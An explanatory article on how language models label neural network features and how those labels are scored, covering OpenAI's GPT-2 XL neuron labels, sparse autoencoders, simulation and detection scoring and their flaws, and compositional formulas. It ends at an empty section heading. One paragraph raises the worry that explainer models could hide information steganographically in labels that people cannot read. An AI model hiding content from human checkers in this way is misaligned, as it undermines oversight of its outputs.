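# Description length and fidelity in explanations of neural network features

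## How a feature is described and how the description is scored

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers. Training determines how the network computes them, and no engineer decides in advance what any of them should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. They often start by picking one number, looking at the inputs on which it is large, and writing down what those inputs have in common, such as "days of the week". To check the description, the researcher hides the true values and asks someone who has only the description to predict them.

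In 2023 OpenAI published short descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the descriptions, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority predicted the neurons' activity poorly. A longer description can cover more cases but takes longer to read, and a long enough one would be no easier to read than the network itself.

### Neurons, activations and features

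Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then each compute a new list from the previous one before the model predicts the next token. A neuron is a fixed position in one of these lists, and its activation is the number in that position for a given token. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron of GPT-2 XL that is active on the word "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, which fits GPT-4's label for it, "days of the week". On most tokens, the activation of a neuron like that is at or near zero.

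Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a language model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share them. Researchers call this superposition. The paper's made-up example is a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together account for about one token in ten thousand.

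Sparse autoencoders are the standard attempt to undo the sharing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes the whole list of numbers at one layer and token, the activation vector x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few pieces from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, each f is the amount of that pattern in x, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes each f as max(0, w·(x − b) + c), where each direction has its own weights w and offset c, so f is zero whenever w·(x − b) + c is negative. Training moves the total towards x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, which is meant to make each direction stand for one thing.

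In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders with up to 131,000 directions, fewer than 60 of which are active at a time. One direction is active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and inactive in a list of frozen pizzas and snacks. The explainer's label mentions prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

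Researchers describe and test neurons and autoencoder directions in the same way, so the word "feature" covers both. The directions tend to be easier to describe, though not all of them are. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation, which researchers would most like to understand, were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

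### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure that most later work copies comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the paper behind OpenAI's 307,200 descriptions. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who set out to improve it, give the main settings. For one neuron it runs like this:

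1. Run GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation on every token. Pick the five excerpts with the highest peaks.
2. Show those five to GPT-4 as a two-column list, with one token and its activation on each line and the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, writes a short label.
3. Open a fresh prompt. Give GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, the label and some excerpts that the explainer never saw, without their activations. It predicts a value between 0 and 10 for every token.
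4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, over all the tokens of the new excerpts together. This number is the simulation score.

The simulator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each possible answer, here the numbers 0 to 10. The prediction for a token is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, so it is usually not a whole number. If the simulator puts 10% on 0, 70% on 1 and 20% on 2, the prediction is 1.1.

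The third step tests the label because the simulator cannot see the neuron's activations. It has only the label, a few worked examples for other neurons, and its general knowledge of text. If its predictions closely match this neuron's activations, the information must have come from the label.

A description could, in principle, carry information about a feature in a form that only a language model can use. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call this worry steganography in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on this literature. They add that Bills and colleagues checked for it by asking people to judge the descriptions, and that people preferred those with high scores. This is some reassurance, but people can prefer one description to another without understanding the neuron.

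A stricter test replaces the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues also tried this test, but it took a lot of compute, and they found correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

The procedure is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of features, includes a modified version of it, *oai_token-act-pair*, among its labelling methods. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) both score descriptions by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

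### Five tokens

Suppose Zhang and Wang's imaginary feature is strongly active on Socrates and half as strongly active on Los Angeles, and the text is "So then Socrates reached LA", with each word as one token.

| | So | then | Socrates | reached | LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from "mentions of Socrates" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "mentions of Socrates and, half as strongly, of Los Angeles" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

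Write a for the true activations, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

The correlation r is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. For the short label, ā is 2.4 and p̄ is 2. The numerator is 56, the two sums under the root are 51.2 and 80, and the square root of their product is 64, so r = 56/64 = 0.875.

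Squaring r gives 0.766, so the predictions explain about 77% of the variance in the true activations after the best linear rescaling. Here the best rescaling multiplies every prediction by 0.7 and adds 1, which turns the row into 1, 1, 8, 1, 1. The remaining squared errors add up to 12, compared with 51.2 for guessing the average every time, so 23% of the variance is unexplained. Neuroscientists use the same measure for models of living neurons. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) points out that the measure is biased there because a living neuron's response varies between trials. A network computes the same activation for the same text each time, so this source of bias does not arise.

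Rescaling makes the scoring more lenient, however. Without it, the short label's squared errors are 2² on "Socrates" and 4² on "LA", and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 20/51.2, or 61%. The longer description shows the effect more clearly. Each of its predictions is 1.25 times the true value, so r = 1 and the rescaled variance explained is 100%, although both predictions above zero are wrong. Without rescaling, they explain 90%. Rescaling makes sense for the simulation score because the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the raw numbers are right.

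Adding seven words to the description covered the missing 23%. Real features may not improve so neatly, but the tradeoff between length and fidelity applies generally. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) writes each description as a list of weighted concepts and treats an ordinary label as a list of length one.

### Misses, false alarms and the choice of text

Correlation combines two kinds of error, missed activations and false alarms, which sensitivity and specificity measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of active tokens that the simulator predicts to be active, and specificity is the share of inactive tokens that it predicts to be inactive. Given "Mentions of Socrates", the simulator identifies one of the two active tokens and produces no false alarms, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. Given the longer description, both are 100%.

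A broader label, "proper names", leads the simulator to predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, which gives a correlation of 0.92. This is higher than the correlation for "mentions of Socrates", and the broader label's sensitivity and specificity on these five tokens are both perfect, because the text happens to contain no name that leaves the feature inactive. Adding two such tokens, "Plato" and "Paris", lowers the correlation for "proper names" to 0.51 and its specificity to 60%, while the correlation for "mentions of Socrates" stays at 0.88. The score depends on the texts as well as the label, so whoever picks the texts has considerable influence over which label scores higher.

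A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand will usually be inactive on all 640 tokens of ten random 64-token excerpts, which leaves no correlation to compute. Bills and colleagues therefore often scored on a mixture, which Huang and colleagues give as five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. The mixture guarantees some activity, but it very rarely includes near misses. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a label that says "2000 and 2001". If n% of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that one of the five random excerpts reveals the mistake is only about 5n%. The label will nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

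EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, criticizes simulation scoring using the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't" is too narrow. Simulation scoring gives the narrow label a low score but tends not to penalize the broad one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether scoring methods detect both kinds of error. It starts with correct predictions, deletes half of the positive ones or adds spurious ones, and checks whether the score drops. Sensitivity alone fails this test. For a neuron that is active on pets, the label "animal" has perfect sensitivity on a set of six animal pictures, but its specificity would be zero. Correlation passes when computed over a full dataset but fails on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

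Detection scoring requires less of the language model than simulation does. The model reads the description and a batch of texts and picks out those on which the feature is active, without identifying the token or predicting the activation's strength. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because autoencoder features are inactive so much of the time that an on-or-off prediction could capture most of their variance. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features would cost $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation, using the same small model at July 2024 prices. However, the inactive examples are still random texts, and EleutherAI concedes that these provide little evidence of whether a description is precise.

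Because features are rarely active, even a description with high specificity can give far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of ten thousand and its description has 99% specificity. In a million texts, the feature is active in 100, and the description gives roughly 10,000 false alarms.

### Bad labels, and features with no short description

A label may score badly because the explainer missed a good short description or because no such description exists. Lee and colleagues attribute OpenAI's low scores to both causes, without saying how much each contributes.

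Explainers miss some of what a feature responds to. For example, Neuronpedia shows one feature of GPT-2 Small with two labels, each from a different explainer. The older model's label refers to names or terms related to "Cal" or "Calibration", and the newer one's refers to calcium, so at least one of them must leave a lot out. Lee and colleagues found that laying out the excerpts more naturally in the prompt raised the average simulation score from 0.24 to 0.29 on a set of relatively well-explained neurons when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. OpenAI got higher scores by having GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise its labels, and human writers still did better than GPT-4. The neurons themselves were unchanged, so some of the original shortfall in scores was due to the explainer.

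But better writers can improve descriptions only up to a point. OpenAI says the behaviour of some neurons may be "impossible to describe succinctly", because they represent many distinct concepts or one that people have no word for. If a feature responds to forty unrelated things, an accurate description has to mention all forty.

When every label tried for a feature is bad, it is hard to tell whether the feature has no good short description or the explainer failed to find it. Bills and colleagues built test cases with known answers, called neuron puzzles, which are artificial activation patterns designed around a simple rule. If an explainer fails on a puzzle, the explainer is at fault, but the same can't be concluded for real features, because no answer is known in advance.

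A feature can also be hard to describe briefly by its input but easy to describe by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. EleutherAI reports another that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks and makes female pronouns more likely to come next. A label that has to describe the input will do badly on features like these, even though one sentence about the output describes each of them well.

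The scoring is also sometimes at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows features that look perfectly interpretable to a reader despite automated scores of 0.6 or less. It also shows eight features that scored above 0.9 but stayed inactive on every new passage written to activate them, though for three of these the cause may be how the passages began.

A feature whose inputs have no short description needs a longer one. This can be a list of weighted concepts or a paragraph, such as those produced by natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models trained to turn an activation vector into text and back. The longest option is the network's own arithmetic, which predicts the feature perfectly but is what the reader wanted explained.

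One open question is how fidelity grows with length. A few more clauses may capture most of what a label misses, as they did for Socrates and Los Angeles, or each further gain may take more words than the last. Another is whether a description that has to be very long to predict well still helps the person who reads it. The prediction tests in this section can answer only the first question, because a simulator doesn't get tired and the tests don't check whether it has understood the description.

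## How much of a feature's activity a one-sentence label predicts

OpenAI found labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300. Huang and colleagues later counted 1,700 in the released data, or about one in 180. A score of 0.8 means that predictions made from the label explain 64% of the variance in the neuron's activity after the best rescaling, so a label that just reaches 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained. OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly.

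Most labels do much worse. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a mean score of 0.160 for 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. A label with that score explains less than 3% of the variance in its neuron's activations.

Human writers, stronger explainer models and revision all raise the scores somewhat, but the scores also depend on the network being explained. OpenAI got higher scores when explaining models that it trained with different activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation). It got lower scores when explaining larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

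These labels don't describe what a neuron's activity does in the model, however well they score. One neuron that is active on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, while another might count sentences. Both would get the same label, and a longer description of full stops wouldn't distinguish them. OpenAI also warns that its labels describe correlations without explaining the mechanism behind them, so a high-scoring label could predict activity very poorly on unusual text.

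### The best labels on purpose-built sentences

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the neurons with scores of 0.8 or more and evaluated their labels by a stricter standard. They interpreted each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else.

To look for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence. They ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded whether the neuron was active. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron is active and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the label covers them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong or ambiguous ones.

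On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases its label covers (precision), and the label covered 50% of the phrases on which the neuron was active (recall, or sensitivity). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56 over the 300 neurons. It was zero when the researchers paired neurons with labels at random.

A label can wrongly predict when a neuron is active. The neuron labeled "days of the week" is inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence but active in another, which is about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labeled "years, specifically four-digit years", is active on 1959 but inactive on 2003.

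This test is harsher than simulation in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero as active. If a neuron were strongly active on weekdays and faintly active on a hundred other things, a label that mentions only weekdays would predict the strong activations well but have poor recall. How much that matters depends on what the faint activations do in the network, which neither test measures.

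Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of only −0.1 with the simulation score. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, since the simulation scores all lay in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. Still, a researcher who picks the neurons with the highest simulation scores from OpenAI's list can't expect to get the most accurate labels.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. In one example, GPT-2 XL is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace a neuron's value with the value it takes when the year is 2000. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. They built similar tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital.

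For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer and replaced the values of a growing share of them, starting with the top few percent. Ranking by GPT-4's labels and scores had about the same effect on the answers as picking neurons at random, except for numbers, where the labels did better than chance. Ranking by how closely each neuron's activations followed the concept in the test inputs did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking produced 80% of the effect.

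The researchers never found a task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. Single neurons are therefore probably the wrong unit for this kind of test, and no label for a single neuron could have passed it. But the activation ranking, which drew on the same neurons in the same numbers, worked much better than the labels did. The activations therefore held information about which neurons mattered that the labels had lost.

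Some of that loss comes from loose wording. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron is active on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. A writer can usually fix this with a few more words. Huang and colleagues would prefer a formal language, such as a programming language, because people would need training to read English strict enough to remove the ambiguity.

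### Labels for autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features get higher scores than neurons. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write labels for more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they gave Llama 40 texts of 32 tokens each. They scored each label on 100 texts where the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it is inactive.

They scored the labels by detection and by a variant they call fuzzing. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Unlike detection, fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. A scorer that guesses gets about half the answers right in both.

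| Labels | Median detection score | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Written for features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The median label brings the scorer about halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Detection scores vary a lot between features, with the middle half falling between 0.63 and 0.85. Labels from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a stronger explainer, weren't much better than Llama's, and both models' labels were about as good as a human writer's.

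The explainer's instructions include "Keep your interpretations short and concise" and "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." An accurate label for a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles would have to list both, which the instructions forbid. The scores in the table are therefore for brief labels with a single theme, and it's hard to say how much of the shortfall would remain if the explainer could write lists. Paulo and colleagues point out that current scoring methods don't account for length. They believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in future scores.

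A label's score also depends on which texts the explainer is given. When Llama was given only the texts with the highest activations for one feature, it wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which got a detection score of 0.74. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, its label also covered zones, cushions and the words "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 0.89, for a label about food and leftovers, to 0.54, for a vague label about words near prepositions and articles.

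Over the whole set, labels written from the texts that activated the feature most strongly had higher specificity and lower sensitivity, and their sensitivity fell quickly as activations got weaker. A researcher who scored labels only on the strongest texts would miss this pattern. They would also miss the false alarms from labels that are too broad, because these occur on texts where the feature is inactive. Random inactive texts rarely include near misses, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using inactive texts that activate other features with similar directions. These would be much harder for a loose label, and many existing labels fail to distinguish such neighbouring features.

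A label can also do well on one score and badly on another, depending on what the scorer has to predict. One feature's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 by fuzzing and 0.19 by simulation. The fuzzing scorer has to tell a marked link from other marked text, and the label is enough for that. The simulator has to predict which pieces of the link are active, which the label doesn't help with. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.90 by fuzzing and 0.43 by detection, because it fits the active words but not the kind of text they appear in.

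### The features that carry the most activation

Detection and fuzzing treat a feature as either on or off. Zhang and Wang argue that this lets some wrong labels pass, and they designed a test that also uses activation strength. A language model gets the label and three texts, one from each of the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and has to rank them by activation. It scores a point only if the whole order is right, which happens one time in six by guessing.

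In a check on 80 artificial features, the ranking test always scored the correct label above a label with the middle and high cases swapped, such as one that makes Los Angeles the strong case and Socrates the weak one. Predicting the activation on a numerical scale, as in simulation, scored the correct label higher for 67 features, and the on-or-off tests did so for at most 22. This qualifies Paulo and colleagues' argument that an on-or-off prediction loses little. Such a prediction may capture most of the variance and still fail to distinguish a right label from a wrong one when both name the same cases.

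Zhang and Wang then applied the test to over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders. They sorted each autoencoder's features by their share of the total activation, because a few features carry much more of it than the rest. Even in autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features carry 7.8% of the activation on a typical input.

Labels got 61.8% of the rankings right for the quarter of features with the largest share, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and about a third of the autoencoders don't show it. It is larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK, where labels scored 61.5% for the top quarter and 69.9% for the bottom quarter. Two of the seven designs showed no significant difference. An autoencoder's average score gives every feature the same weight, so it slightly overstates how readable the autoencoder is, but these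 results don't mean the important features are unreadable.

The explainer might have caused this result, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 28 autoencoders and told the explainer to write longer explanations. The difference between the two groups persisted. Length may still help, because longer explanations could raise both groups' scores without changing the difference. A stronger check used 210 autoencoders that the researchers trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no labels or language models. Again, the features with the largest share were less likely to stay within a single concept. For at least some features, then, a single-theme label can't be accurate because the feature itself covers more than one concept.

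Accurate labels can also make two features look more different than they are. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang found that adding either feature's direction to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its output. Labels that describe only the inputs would make these features seem unrelated, however long the labels were.

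### Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

All these scores rest on a sample of texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests how much a feature's score changes with the sample, using about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which is

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

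The variance within a feature is how much its score moves when the researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the label. A reliability of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a reliability near 0 means a feature's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next. The estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

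| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |

(The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.)

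Simulation scores barely change when someone rephrases the label, but they fall to nothing when the texts are redrawn at random from the same source. A low score on texts from a new source is less serious, because a feature may really behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia. A difference between sources can't explain a low score on a new draw from the same source.

Each new draw seems to have changed both the label and the test texts, so both may have contributed to the result. The labels stayed similar from one draw to the next by standard measures of text similarity, which suggests that the test texts account for most of the result. But those measures are crude, and would rate "the year 2000" and "the years 2000 and 2001" as nearly the same, although the second can be twice as broad as the first.

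Sample size probably matters too. Each source consisted of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand would be active about 32 times per source, so there are few active examples to draw from. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over ten million tokens and scored each label on 200 texts, so their scores should be steadier, although the results above don't include a figure for that set-up.

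If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging over k draws raises a reliability of ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological test theory. Detection has ρ = 0.178 for Pythia, so reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 14 draws. For Apertus, where ρ = 0.071, it would take 40. The estimates for simulation are below zero, so the formula can't be used to find a number of draws that would help.

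Scores averaged over many features are much steadier than scores for individual features, so a claim about the average label can be reliable even when a claim about a particular label is not. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four sources of text. But the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

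Comparing averages from different papers is risky. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the mean simulation score for Pythia's autoencoder features ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, far above the 0.160 for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Some of that gap may reflect a real advantage of autoencoders, but the two studies also used different simulators and chose texts differently.

### High scores without reading the label

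Chen found that some scoring sets reveal the correct answers without the label. Chen examined 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The active texts in these runs are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the ninth token has the highest activation, because the software cuts the text around the token with the highest activation. The software almost always marks the ninth token in active texts and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets 97.9% of the answers right, averaged over active and inactive texts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the scoring.

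Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to guess which version had placed the marks in the inactive texts. If the software had spread those marks at random, the rule would get 88.0%. A different rule, which only counts the marks, gets 96.9% wherever they are placed.

OpenAI's scoring set for GPT-2 XL has a similar weakness, because it lists each neuron's five strongest texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token gives a mean score of 0.227, well above the 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 is weak evidence that a label is accurate.

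The rule works because a simulation score mixes two abilities, telling active texts from inactive ones and telling active tokens from inactive tokens inside a text. Chen separates them with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between text averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation within texts is r_w, and the correlation between text averages is r_b. Someone who knew only each text's true average activation, and predicted it for every token in that text, would score exactly η. For the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, so this person would score higher than GPT-4.

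Simulators do use the labels. Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that a token's position did not help predict the feature's activity. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels clearly carry information about their features, but how much of it the score reflects depends on the simulator.

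The same was true on OpenAI's own texts, where Jev scored 0.197 with the same labels that scored 0.160 with GPT-4, although most of the gain came from telling texts apart. The simulator therefore accounts for some of the apparent failure of the labels.

It's also unclear whether the giveaways change which features score highest. For 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the clean passages, and Chen found no evidence that the position of the peak had reordered the features. But this result comes from one simulator and a small sample. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the label, which seems like the least a report should include.

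### Judging a feature without any label

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test features without using a label. They show a person five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the other activates different features but not this one. The person has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The active tokens are marked in the four texts, and about the same number of random tokens are marked in the odd one, so counting the marks helps little.

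The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 autoencoder features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

Asking people to find the odd text helps show whether a bad score comes from the label or the feature, which label scores alone can't show. If people can reliably find the odd text but the label scores badly, the active texts have something recognizable in common that the label failed to express, though it may be hard to express in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that a feature must have a short meaning in words to be interpretable. They count a feature as interpretable if a person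 can tell its active texts from its inactive ones.

The scores from this test had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores for the same features but only 0.48 with detection scores. The square of 0.48 is 0.23, so how recognizable a feature is to a person accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in detection scores. Noise explains some of the mismatch. The researchers saw only 10 to 20 questions for each feature, and with 15 questions a true rate of 64% would vary by about 12 percentage points by chance. The higher correlation with fuzzing is surprising, since fuzzing did so badly on repeated draws and on Chen's rules. One possible reason is that features closely tied to particular words are easy for people, fuzzing scorers and simple rules.

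A low score on the odd-one-out test is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature responds to forty unrelated things, all equally often. Four random texts that activate it will show four different things 86% of the time, and then the odd text doesn't stand out. The person will do little better than guessing, although a list of the forty things would predict the feature perfectly. A low score therefore shows that four examples aren't enough to convey the feature, but doesn't rule out a description that would.

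### What this means for comparing short and long descriptions

A researcher can measure how much a paragraph adds to a label for the same feature by scoring both on the same texts. Scoring them on different texts would be close to useless for a single feature, because its scores vary so much from one sample to another. When the texts are the same, simulation and detection scores are fairly insensitive to mere wording, so a clear difference probably reflects what the descriptions contain.

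A handful of texts is too few to determine which label is better for a single feature. Chen had 105 labels for 49 features, or about two per feature, and used ten passages to find the better one. When he split the passages in half, the better label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features. A researcher needs many more texts, or enough features that the errors average out.

The choice of texts can also hide the benefit of longer descriptions. Writers use extra words to add cases that the short label misses and to rule out cases that it wrongly covers. The added cases often have weaker activations, and a set of the strongest texts and a few random ones contains hardly any of them. It also contains few near misses, so ruling them out rarely raises the score. For the neuron from Huang and colleagues that is active only on "2000", correcting the label "2000 and 2001" to "2000"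 would usually leave the score unchanged. If longer descriptions score no better on texts like these, that is weak evidence against them.

Other flaws favour the longer description. Chen found that EleutherAI's scoring software, by default, draws the explainer's texts and the test texts in the same way, so the explainer has already seen ten of the 50 test texts for every feature. An explainer writing a paragraph could quote from those ten, which a one-sentence label leaves little room to do. A paragraph can also include the usual subject of the active texts, which raises the simulation score by helping the simulator tell active texts from inactive ones, even though it doesn't help predict which tokens are active. Using fresh test texts would remove the benefit of quoting, and reporting the correlation within texts separately would show how well the description predicts which tokens are active.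 Giving the simulator a paragraph of the same length about a different feature would show how much of the score comes from length alone.

The gap between a label's score and a perfect score is a poor guide to how much a longer description would help, because some of the gap comes from the simulator's own mistakes, and a better description won't remove all of those. A label that scores 0.3 might already contain most of what any description could convey to that simulator, or very little of it. The only way to find out is to write a longer description and score it on the same texts.

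## Experiments that make the description longer

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) compared shorter and longer descriptions of neurons in an image network. When the maximum length was raised from one concept to ten, the average score on the same images rose by 68%, but only from 0.059 to 0.099 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Each neuron has an activation at every position in the image, so it can be active in one corner and inactive elsewhere. They counted a neuron as active at the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its own values. The images had pixel-by-pixel annotations for 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

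A description is a formula that joins these concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It predicts that the neuron is active wherever the formula is true. The score, intersection over union (IoU), compares the two sets of pixels:

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where the neuron is active, the formula is true, or both)

IoU doesn't count pixels where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false, so the large area where both are true doesn't raise a formula's score. IoU can be converted to F1, the score Huang and colleagues used for OpenAI's labels, with F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An IoU of 0.059 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.11, and 0.099 to 0.18.

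There are too many possible formulas to try them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an expression for the number of candidates, which comes to about 12 billion at length three for 1,105 concepts joined by OR, AND or AND NOT. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. They scored each concept on its own, kept the ten best, extended each of those with one more concept in every possible way, and repeated the selection and extension up to a maximum length.

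| Neuron | Best formula found | Concepts | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 483 | water | 1 | 0.14 |
| 483 | water OR river | 2 | 0.15 |
| 483 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 3 | 0.16 |
| 106 | bullring | 1 | 0.05 |
| 106 | a three-concept formula | 3 | 0.12 |
| 106 | any of eight sports venues, but NOT football field and NOT railing | 10 | 0.17 |
| Mean of all neurons | | 1 | 0.059 |
| Mean of all neurons | | up to 10 | 0.099 |

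For neuron 106, the first two added concepts raise the score by 0.035 each, and the next seven raise it by about 0.007 each. Mu and Andreas found diminishing returns for the average neuron after length ten and stopped there.

The number of concepts in a formula also depends on the vocabulary. "Sports fields except football fields" is five words in English, but the formula for neuron 106 needs ten concepts because it has to list the venues one by one. A long formula can therefore stand for a simple idea, and a reader who spots the idea doesn't have to remember the list.

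### How an unrelated concept raises the score

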